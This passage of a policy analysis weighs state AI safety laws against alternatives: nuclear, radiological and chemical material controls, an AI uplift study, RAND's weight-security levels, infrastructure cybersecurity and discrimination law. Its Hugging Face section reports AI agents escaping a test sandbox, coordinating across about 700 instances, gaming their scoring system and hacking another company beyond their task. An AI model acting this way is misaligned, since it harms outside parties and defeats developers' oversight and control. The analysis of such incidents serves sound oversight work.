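Knowledge of bomb design spread much sooner than access to nuclear material. In 1964 the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked physicists with new doctorates and no access to secrets to design a bomb from published information. Within about three years they produced a design the laboratory considered credible. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon in the six decades since, although much more information is now public. An AI model that explained bomb design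 would supply knowledge that was already easier to get than the material.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the companies that hold nuclear material, while the Energy Department guards the government's weapons stocks. The strictest NRC rules apply to Category I, which starts at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 2 kilograms of plutonium. A Category I licensee needs vaults, alarms, armed guards and background checks, and must account for its material closely enough to notice a theft. The two plants with these licenses are in Virginia and Tennessee.

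These rules may change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed in June to revise its security requirements for efficiency. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), warned that plant owners could "dramatically weaken" their defenses. The warning mainly concerns attackers causing a meltdown. Ordinary reactor fuel contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb.

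As long as nuclear material stays locked up, rules on AI developers add little protection against a group that wants to build a nuclear weapon. But a model might help someone plan a theft or smuggle material across a border, and an American license does not protect a poorly guarded store in another country.

### Radioactive sources

A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. It causes no nuclear explosion, and its radioactive material is much easier to find than the material for a nuclear weapon because hospitals, construction firms and oil drillers use it every day. Regulators rank radioactive sources from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports in *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) that the United States has about 80,000 category 1 and 2 quantities of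 radioactive material.

Most holders of radioactive material get their licenses from a state, under agreements that transfer licensing of most such material from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to the states. When 39 states had agreements, they regulated about 88 percent of all licenses, according to the NRC. Indiana became the 41st state with an agreement in September 2026, Newsroom America reported.

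Anyone with category 1 or 2 material must investigate the people who can reach it unescorted, take their fingerprints, detect and respond to intruders, and plan with the local police. Anyone selling it must also confirm the buyer's license with the authority that issued it. For category 3 material, a seller can rely on a paper copy of the license.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested this weaker rule. According to its report *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators set up shell companies, forged a license, and bought category 3 material from two American vendors. They refused the deliveries so the material would go safely back to the vendors. GAO concluded that repeated purchases might add up to a category 2 quantity, an amount that should have triggered the stricter checks.

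In an earlier test, in 2016, GAO invented three companies and applied for real licenses for them, the Exchange Monitor reported. Regulators rejected two of the applications, but an official approved the third without looking closely at the business. A determined buyer might therefore get past the controls with either a forged license or a genuine one.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has changed little since 2022. It sent licensees a notice reminding them to verify licenses before transferring material. Its staff drafted a rule that would have required sellers of category 3 material to check an NRC database or contact the licensing authority. In March 2024 the commissioners announced that they were "unable to reach a decision", and the NRC dropped the rule (*Radioactive Source Security and Accountability*, 2024). GAO found no further action on it as of March 2026. The NRC also postponed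 work on features that would make licenses harder to forge, and now expects to finish testing them in early 2027.

GAO and the NRC disagree partly about what counts as harm. GAO estimates that a single category 3 quantity in a dirty bomb could cause billions of dollars in socioeconomic costs, even if the radiation killed few people. According to GAO's second *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* report, from 2024, the NRC had not built such costs into its regulations. It had also not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made to it since 2012, whereas three other federal agencies had implemented almost all of theirs. GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the NRC to track category 3 material centrally and verify the licenses.

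The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now wants to relax the rules for categories 1 and 2 as well. Under its April 2026 proposal, licensees would train security staff every three years instead of every year, and would no longer check weekly that category 2 material is still there or reinvestigate employees every ten years. The commission argues that no reinvestigation since 2013 has led a licensee to withdraw someone's access, and that people who use a source daily would notice if it disappeared, though this second argument is weaker for a source in storage. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

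The proposal contains the best official figures on the cost of source security. The NRC expects savings of $111.7 million over ten years, including $70.9 million from less frequent training and $32.1 million from ending the weekly checks. That averages about $11,600 a year for each of the 960 licensees. Complying with the whole set of rules costs more, since most of them would remain. Even so, all 960 licensees together would save an average of about $11.2 million a year, only slightly more than the $10 million used earlier as a high estimate of one large AI developer's yearly cost under the three state laws.

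### Industrial chemicals

Until 2023, the main federal security program for chemical sites was the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which the Department of Homeland Security started in 2007. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) judged sites mainly by the amounts and concentrations of dangerous chemicals they held. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, CISA classed about 3,200 of the 45,000 sites as high-risk. Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, let inspectors in, and have workers with access to sensitive areas checked against the government's terrorist watchlist.

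The program's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, Axios (2023) reported. Supporters later tried to revive it through Representative Laurel Lee's amendment to the annual defense bill, according to the compliance company 3E. Congress had still not restored the program when GAO reported in September 2026.

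CISA can no longer make a site report its chemicals, inspect it, or order it to fix a weakness. A company can still build a fence, but it can't check its workers against the watchlist because only the government has access to it. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year, so it has also cut back the voluntary help it offered in place of CFATS. GAO recommended voluntary watchlist checks, but the department declined, pointing out that it no longer had the legal framework that had supported the old checks.

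Nobody has measured how much safety the country lost. CISA used to find security gaps on about a third of its site visits, an agency official told Congress, according to Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress*. GAO could not examine the inspection record because CISA no longer keeps the data in a reviewable form. The watchlist checks covered about 500,000 people and found 13 matches. They cost the government about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. That is a low price if even one of the 13 people was planning an attack, though a match does not prove that anyone was.

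International controls on precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, are still in force. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists called schedules:

- Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total.
- Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and precursors that have some commercial uses but that industry does not make in large quantities.
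- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, American companies that handle listed chemicals above set amounts must declare their activities to the Commerce Department, and some must admit international inspectors. The threshold for producing a Schedule 3 chemical is 30 tonnes a year. That suits a treaty meant mainly to catch governments building arsenals, but a terrorist needs far less. Chlorine, which was used as a weapon in the First World War, is on none of the schedules because it has so many ordinary uses, although using it as a weapon is still illegal.

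Controls on materials may do little to stop a determined group. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals through front companies, made the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had trained chemists and a great deal of money, yet its sarin was impure and the attack killed far fewer people than it might have. Making the weapon well was harder for the cult than buying the ingredients. Good technical advice might therefore help a chemical attacker more than someone who wants a nuclear bomb, which would make safeguards on AI models more valuable against chemical weapons, provided the models can give such advice.

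### How much AI models help

The broadest test of that question is an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Some had only internet search, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and used the model to revise it the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

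The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the model improved scores for both new plans and revisions by a statistically significant amount of at least a tenth of the scale. Only radiological plans met this standard, and biological plans showed the least uplift of the four types.

| Weapon | Model-assisted plans with instruction rated expert-level or better | Graders' estimated chance of delivering the weapon, with the model | Material uplift |
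|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The most surprising result is the chemical one, where the model often gave instruction as good as an expert teacher's, but the technical quality of the plans did not improve measurably over what people managed with a search engine. In the nuclear test, participants had to plan how to acquire nuclear material and smuggle it across a border, so the result is not evidence about building a bomb.

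Amazon then trained the model to address the radiological problem and updated its content filters. In a second test, the model no longer crossed the threshold. This is good evidence that a developer can find and reduce a danger before release. But Amazon did this as part of its own safety process, and the state laws don't require any particular test or safeguard.

The study probably underestimates uplift. Each group had only about 35 to 49 people per weapon, and a model that greatly helped people write new plans would have failed the test if it did not also help with revisions. In at least one domain, the two measures moved in opposite directions. But nobody carried out the plans, so the graders' estimates of success are informed guesses.

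Other recent evaluations reveal less about these weapons. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) sets a demanding threshold, requiring that a model enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. The chemical test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is multiple-choice, and the report cautions that a high score does not by itself show an ability to make weapons. Neither Amazon's planning exercise nor the Beam test involved laboratory work like that in the biology trial with 153 novices.

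### Where material controls can replace safeguards on models

Controls work better on rare materials than on those that industry uses widely, so their value as an alternative to state rules on AI training varies even among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

| Weapon | Main gap in the material controls | How far they reduce the need for rules on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Theft and smuggling, especially abroad | Greatly |
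| Radiological | Sellers need not confirm a category 3 license with the regulator | Partly, and more if the NRC closed the gap |
| Chemical | No mandatory federal anti-terrorism program for high-risk sites since 2023, and little control over small purchases | Little at present |

The radiological gap deserves the most attention because Amazon confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons, and GAO's investigators bought ingredients for such weapons with a forged license. A database check before each sale would block purchases made with forged licenses, whichever AI model the buyer had used, including an open one without Amazon's filters. The check would be a much more direct remedy than a published safety framework, and probably a cheap one.

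The state laws may not cover much of this danger. A dirty bomb might injure too few people to meet their definition of catastrophic risk. Much of the "billions" GAO cites could be the cost of evacuations and lost business, which a court might not count as property damage.

Congress could bring back the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which would make chemical theft and insider attacks harder. It would do much less to stop a buyer who orders modest amounts from ordinary suppliers, as Aum Shinrikyo's front companies did. Safeguards on AI models could still help against that buyer, but according to Amazon's evidence, a search engine was about as useful as the model tested for the technical part of planning a chemical attack.

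## Cybersecurity standards for AI developers and likely targets

Critics of state AI laws who recommend good cybersecurity instead could mean that governments should require AI developers to protect their model weights and internal systems from thieves, or that they should require hospitals, utilities and software makers to defend themselves better. Protecting weights keeps a dangerous model away from thieves but does nothing for a hospital with an outdated server. If the hospital improves its own defenses, it is better protected against every attacker, whatever AI model they use, but it has to pay for the improvements.

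### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of security at AI companies often use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024). The report draws on interviews with about 30 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to bribing an employee. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
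|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
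| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in commercial use, eight independent layers |

Strong security in one area does not make up for a gap in another. Even if a developer's software is very secure, attackers can still steal its model weights by bribing an employee or finding a forgotten copy on a less secure server.

The hardware limit at SL4 caps how fast data can leave the system. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the hardware let out only 1 megabyte per second, copying them would take 23 days, which would give the company time to notice. The model could still send its users more than 150,000 words of text a second. The limit would also slow down a model that tried to copy itself to an outside computer. RAND's experts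 disagreed about this measure, and some thought it would be ineffective and severely hamper legitimate use.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A legislator who wrote SL4 into law would therefore have to take a side in a technical dispute. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

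Researchers have since tried to make SL5 achievable. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it, and the first revision of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. In July, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the approach to the methods companies use to build better models. These are harder to protect than weights, because an employee can give away a valuable method in a short conversation.

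### What developers say about their own security

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced a security standard for its new model, Claude Opus 4, meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. The standard is close to RAND's SL3, which also covers insiders. Anthropic (2026) published a new version of its voluntary safety policy in February. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's security must now protect against insiders too. The policy also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had not clearly committed to everything it recommended for others.

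These statements describe what a company intends, and outsiders can do little to check them. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, could only estimate the companies' actual security levels because none had stated them publicly. The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. A company that allowed this would fall short of SL2, however secure its data centers were.

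Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a company's defenses would help a thief. But secrecy makes it hard for customers or the public to put pressure on a company with weak security. An inspector who could see the defenses without publishing them would solve this problem, and Illinois's yearly audits may partly do so from 2028.

### Security duties already in the state laws

California's SB 53 already requires a large developer's safety framework to cover the cybersecurity practices that keep insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased model weights (Mayer Brown, 2025). "Unreleased" appears to include the weights of models that customers use over the internet, because the developer does not share those weights.

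SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security, so a developer could comply with defenses no stronger than SL1. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed went further by requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections, as Americans for Responsible Innovation noted, but the final text follows California's approach.

Security is one of the least controversial subjects in these laws. CSIS found security measures in all but one of the nine frameworks it compared. The exception was Anthropic's proposal to legislators, and CSIS called the omission surprising. Some critics of SB 1047 also accepted security duties. The Foundation for American Innovation would have limited the bill's pre-training duties to operations and cybersecurity, and it wanted Congress rather than California to adopt the best parts of the bill.

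A law that kept only the security duties would therefore be a shorter version of the state rules for the same developers. It could be less demanding than SB 53 if developers only had to describe their security practices, or more demanding if they had to reach SL4. Reaching SL4 could change how a company trains its models, because RAND's levels apply during training as well as afterwards.

### What protecting the weights leaves out

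A paying customer can misuse a model without stealing it. RAND's study does not cover misuse by people with lawful access, so a developer could reach SL5 and still sell a criminal a subscription to a model that helps with cyberattacks. Preventing that requires safeguards on the model's answers and checks on its users.

Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. RAND counts this as a form of theft. SL3 includes limits on the number of requests per login, but a determined group can open many accounts.

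Security no longer protects a model's weights once the company publishes them, because anyone can then download a copy, or once a thief has stolen them. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief could have produced a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, for less than $5. Stronger security for the leading American models might delay criminals from getting equally good ones, but it cannot affect models whose developers choose to publish the weights.

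### Rules for hospitals, utilities and software

Strengthening the defenses of likely targets avoids these problems because it also protects against attacks that use stolen or open models. The federal government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, water and health care. Their rules are very different, and many are too old to have been written with AI in mind.

| Target | Main federal requirement | Important gap |
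|---|---|---|
| Power plants and long-distance transmission lines | Mandatory security standards, with fines that can exceed $1 million a day | Mostly leaves out local distribution lines |
| Hospitals | A duty under the health privacy law HIPAA to assess risks and protect electronic patient records | Concerns records more than medical equipment |
| Oil and gas pipelines | Security directives issued after the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 | Covers only pipelines that officials designate as critical |
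| Water utilities serving more than 3,300 people | A risk assessment every five years, including cyber risks | The utility certifies its own assessment |
| Ordinary websites and commercial software | No general security standard | Depends on contracts, lawsuits and the owner's judgment |

In 2022 Congress told CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rules.

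States have added their own requirements. New York makes hospitals run a cybersecurity program and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, the same deadline the RAISE Act sets for AI developers. California requires businesses to protect certain personal information with reasonable security and to notify people after a breach. These rules apply whether or not an attacker used AI.

Cybersecurity rules for likely targets can provoke the same complaints as rules for AI developers. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Missouri, Arkansas, Iowa and associations of water utilities challenged the policy in court, and the agency withdrew it that October. Water utilities therefore still face lighter federal cybersecurity requirements than power plants, though an attack on either could endanger the public.

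The list of sectors can also leave out important targets. Starks (2026), in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*, reports that biotechnology companies do not fit neatly into any one sector. In September, shortly after the medical device maker Boston Scientific and the drug company Amgen disclosed cyberattacks, members of Congress introduced two bills that would have CISA do more to protect biotechnology companies. Some experts and industry groups want the government to add AI to the list. That would bring AI developers more help from federal security officials, but would not by itself require them to meet any particular level of security.

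### The PHP emergency

Quick repairs to widely used software can protect many websites. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Security researchers had found the flaws while auditing the software with models from OpenAI and Google.

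News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

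This is encouraging evidence for defense. Researchers found these flaws first, using the same kind of AI that helps attackers find them, and a single repair could protect any site that installed it. A rule that kept developers from releasing models with strong cyber skills might have left the flaws for a criminal to discover.

But a fix protects only the sites that install it, and publishing it can show attackers where to look. To use invented figures, if 10 million servers had the flaws and owners repaired 95 percent of them within five days, 500,000 would still be open to attack. Older cases suggest that the remaining servers can stay vulnerable for a long time. RAND describes the SamSam ransomware, which between 2015 and 2018 exploited flaws that had been known since 2010 to 2012. It also describes a breach of the password manager LastPass that began with a flaw whose fix had been available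 for more than two years.

Hospitals and utilities often have more trouble installing fixes than website owners do. A hospital may be unable to switch off a machine that is monitoring patients, and a small water utility may have no one who knows how to update its pumps' controllers. A mandatory deadline for installing fixes would help only if hospitals and utilities had the staff and spare equipment to meet it. Quick patching also doesn't stop an attacker who uses a stolen password or a flaw that no one else knows about.

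### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, and no outside criminal was involved.

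The best outside account of the attack on Hugging Face is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for ways to fool the automated scoring system, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway.

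Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This damage was far below the state laws' threshold for catastrophic harm. The incident matters more as evidence that a developer can lose control of many agents at once during an ordinary test.

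A standard for protecting weights would not have been aimed at this danger, because nobody was trying to steal a model, but some of the same measures might have helped. For SL5, RAND recommends storing weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. Isolating the test network in the same way would have made the attack on Hugging Face much harder. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the agents or caught them sooner, but the company could not have patched a flaw that nobody had reported, and agents kept out of one company might have tried another.

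A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended the decision that SB 53 did not require a report, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Governor Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law's framework duty covers models that circumvent oversight inside the company, but it lets the developer choose the precautions.

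Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is plausible, because the bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested autonomous behavior, or a serious failure of the developer's controls, demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A report after the attack would not have prevented it, but an earlier report might have helped more. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The bill's audits and pre-training duties might also have helped, but only if the models exceeded its thresholds.

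The rule best suited to this case would require developers to isolate and monitor dangerous tests, and to stop them when agents escape. Xinhua reports that OpenAI has since made its test environments more isolated, tightened limits on internet access and increased monitoring. None of the proposed alternatives could easily replace such a rule, because it would apply to a company's laboratory rather than to its customers or suppliers. The rule need not dictate how a company trains its models, though it would affect training if the company also let agents practice hacking then.

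### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in and other incidents, using laws that predate modern AI. He alleges that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also asks the court to end a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

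According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said every major AI lab had identified the same challenge and OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

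The suit tests the critics' view that states should enforce general laws instead of writing special ones for AI. If Bonta wins, existing law will have applied to an incident that SB 53's reporting rule did not cover. But the state acted four months after the attack and says it still does not know how many incidents there were. Officials elsewhere also have trouble getting information. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a group of attorneys general who have had to ask the company for details. A duty to report every serious loss of control would have let all of them start sooner.

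General law is not necessarily a lighter burden. The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum of $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. But Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under a court order. Such an order could affect OpenAI's work on models it sells in every state, and OpenAI could not have known the terms in advance. A written rule on isolating dangerous tests would be more predictable.

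### What better security costs

RAND warns that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next, though it does not estimate the cost of any level. Reaching SL1 mostly means using ordinary commercial products well. SL4 may require a company to change how it sets up its data centers, and it reduces productivity and convenience much more. Some measures for SL5 could take years to put in place.

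The largest drawback of strict security may be slower research. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer. A researcher with a new idea might have to wait for a colleague's approval and a security review before trying it on a full-sized model. This would also delay safety researchers who study a model's internal workings. RAND thinks well-designed software that lets people use the weights but not copy them can considerably reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

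Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on research staff, and security controls slow their work by 5 percent. The lost work would be worth $50 million a year, five times the earlier high estimate of $10 million for what the three state laws cost a large developer. The 5 percent is a guess, but the example shows why a mandatory SL4 standard might burden developers more than the laws it was meant to replace.

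A company would pay some of this cost even without a law, because its weights are valuable. RAND cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. But a company that considers only its own losses has too little reason to guard against a theft that would mainly hurt other people. This is the best argument for a legal minimum, and it is stronger for models that could help with weapons or large cyberattacks than for models that are merely expensive to train.

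Securing the likely targets costs more in total than securing AI developers because there are so many more of them. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed stricter security rules for patient records, including encryption and multifactor login. The department estimated that the rules would cost about $9 billion in the first year, 180 times what five AI developers would pay at $10 million each. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the health rules would also protect patients from criminals who never use AI.

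*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), in which the California Attorney General's Office announced the suit against OpenAI, objected to making the public "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from the company's experiments. A security mandate for hospitals alone would leave that cost with the hospitals and their patients, unless the government paid for the improvements or made AI developers contribute.

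## Enforcing discrimination law against employers, lenders and AI vendors

Discrimination law already applies to decisions made with AI, so a state could rely on it without writing a new rule or waiting for Congress. It could not replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which do not address discrimination. It is an alternative to Colorado's SB 205, California's AB 1018 and other measures that require companies to look for bias before anyone complains.

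### How existing law treats a decision made with AI

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, bars discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Separate federal laws cover discrimination based on age or disability, and discrimination in housing and credit. None of these laws exempts an employer or lender that left the decision to software.

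Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people worse because of a protected characteristic. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a suit by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had discovered the rule by applying twice with different birth dates.

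Few employers write a rule that blunt. More often, a program learns a bias from past hiring decisions that nobody intended, so rejected applicants have to rely on disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognized such claims in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. A case has up to three steps:

1. The applicant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparate impact.
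2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Federal guidelines generally find evidence of adverse impact when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (80%) of another's. If a screening program selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from another, the first group's rate is 60% of the second's, which is below the threshold. The EEOC calls the four-fifths threshold "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

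The guideline can mislead when there are very few or very many applicants. If the program had selected 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 5 of 10 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.6, but a gap of two people could easily be chance. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap in rates that large less than once in 200 times. A program that selected 48 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other would pass with a ratio of 0.96. But with 100,000 applicants in each group, it would turn away 2,000 more people from one group than the other, far more than chance would explain. A popular vendor's software can easily screen that many applicants.

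Suppose the employer in this example proves that the program's scores predict good work. The applicants might then show that the program penalizes gaps in work history, and that a version without this penalty predicts good work equally well but selects 37 people from one group and 43 from the other. The ratio would rise to 0.86. Software makes this step easier in principle, because a vendor can run the same applications through several versions of a program, which nobody can do with a human recruiter. The applicants need access to the program and its data to do the same. The employer cannot fix the problem by giving one group extra points, because Title VII forbids adjusting test scores by race or sex.

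Age claims are harder to win. The employer needs to prove only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the law does not require it to use a less discriminatory alternative. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law.

### Cases against vendors and lenders

The most important test of existing law is Mobley v. Workday, a suit in federal court in the Northern District of California. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm had discriminated against him. Workday sells hiring software and did not employ the recruiters who rejected him. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin nevertheless let the suit proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers'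 agent, because Mobley alleged that they had delegated part of their applicant selection to it. If that reasoning stands, discrimination law applies to AI vendors as well as their customers.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she let claims under California law continue because Workday has its headquarters there, Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported. The applicants now want to bring nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability.

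Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to reject those classes and break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that each employer enables and configures the features, and that recruiters make the decisions. It also says that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. The applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

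These are one side's arguments, but they show how hard such a case is to prove. The comparison between the two sets of employers could be informative if it measured rejection rates by age. But Workday says the data the applicants got from it does not include ages, so their expert did not analyze age. Four years after Mobley sued, no court will have decided whether the software discriminates.

A state investigation can be faster. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest's lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by considering the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, and that the company had not tested the model for disparate impact. It also alleged that an automatic rule rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. No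 court ruled on these allegations. To settle these claims under general law, Earnest agreed to set up written controls and test its models, which are much the same duties that SB 205 would have put on every lender.

In January 2026 two job seekers in California sued another hiring vendor, Eightfold AI, under a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports under the act, which gives people the right to see and dispute what a reporting company tells an employer about them. The suit does not allege discrimination, but a win would give rejected applicants some of the information they would need for a discrimination claim.

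Some states have adapted their discrimination laws to make such cases easier. California's employment rules have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court can consider whether a company tested its system for bias. The rules do not require testing, but a company that has not tested its system will find it harder to defend itself.

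Illinois's amended Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a substitute for protected characteristics. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in hiring and similar decisions. Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which took effect in October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defense to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The Connecticut rule probably changes little, because employers never had a general defense that a computer made the decision.

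### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While these states strengthened their laws, the federal government largely stopped enforcing its own rules against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and to reduce use of the doctrine as far as possible. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley's theory in 2024, but in September 2025 it told its staff to close pending complaints based on disparate impact.

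The order could not repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue employers themselves. But they lose an agency that could investigate at public expense and demand an employer's records before any trial. In December 2025 the Justice Department also repealed its disparate impact rules for programs that receive federal money. Private lawsuits cannot replace government enforcement there, because the Supreme Court held in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that private individuals cannot enforce such rules in court.

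This retreat weakens the case for relying on existing law. Perault and Ramaswamy advise enforcing general law instead of regulating developers, but that depends on officials who are willing to enforce it. Those officials now work mainly for the states, and the White House wants to limit what they can do as well. In March 2026 it called on Congress to preempt state AI restrictions concerning both safety and discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

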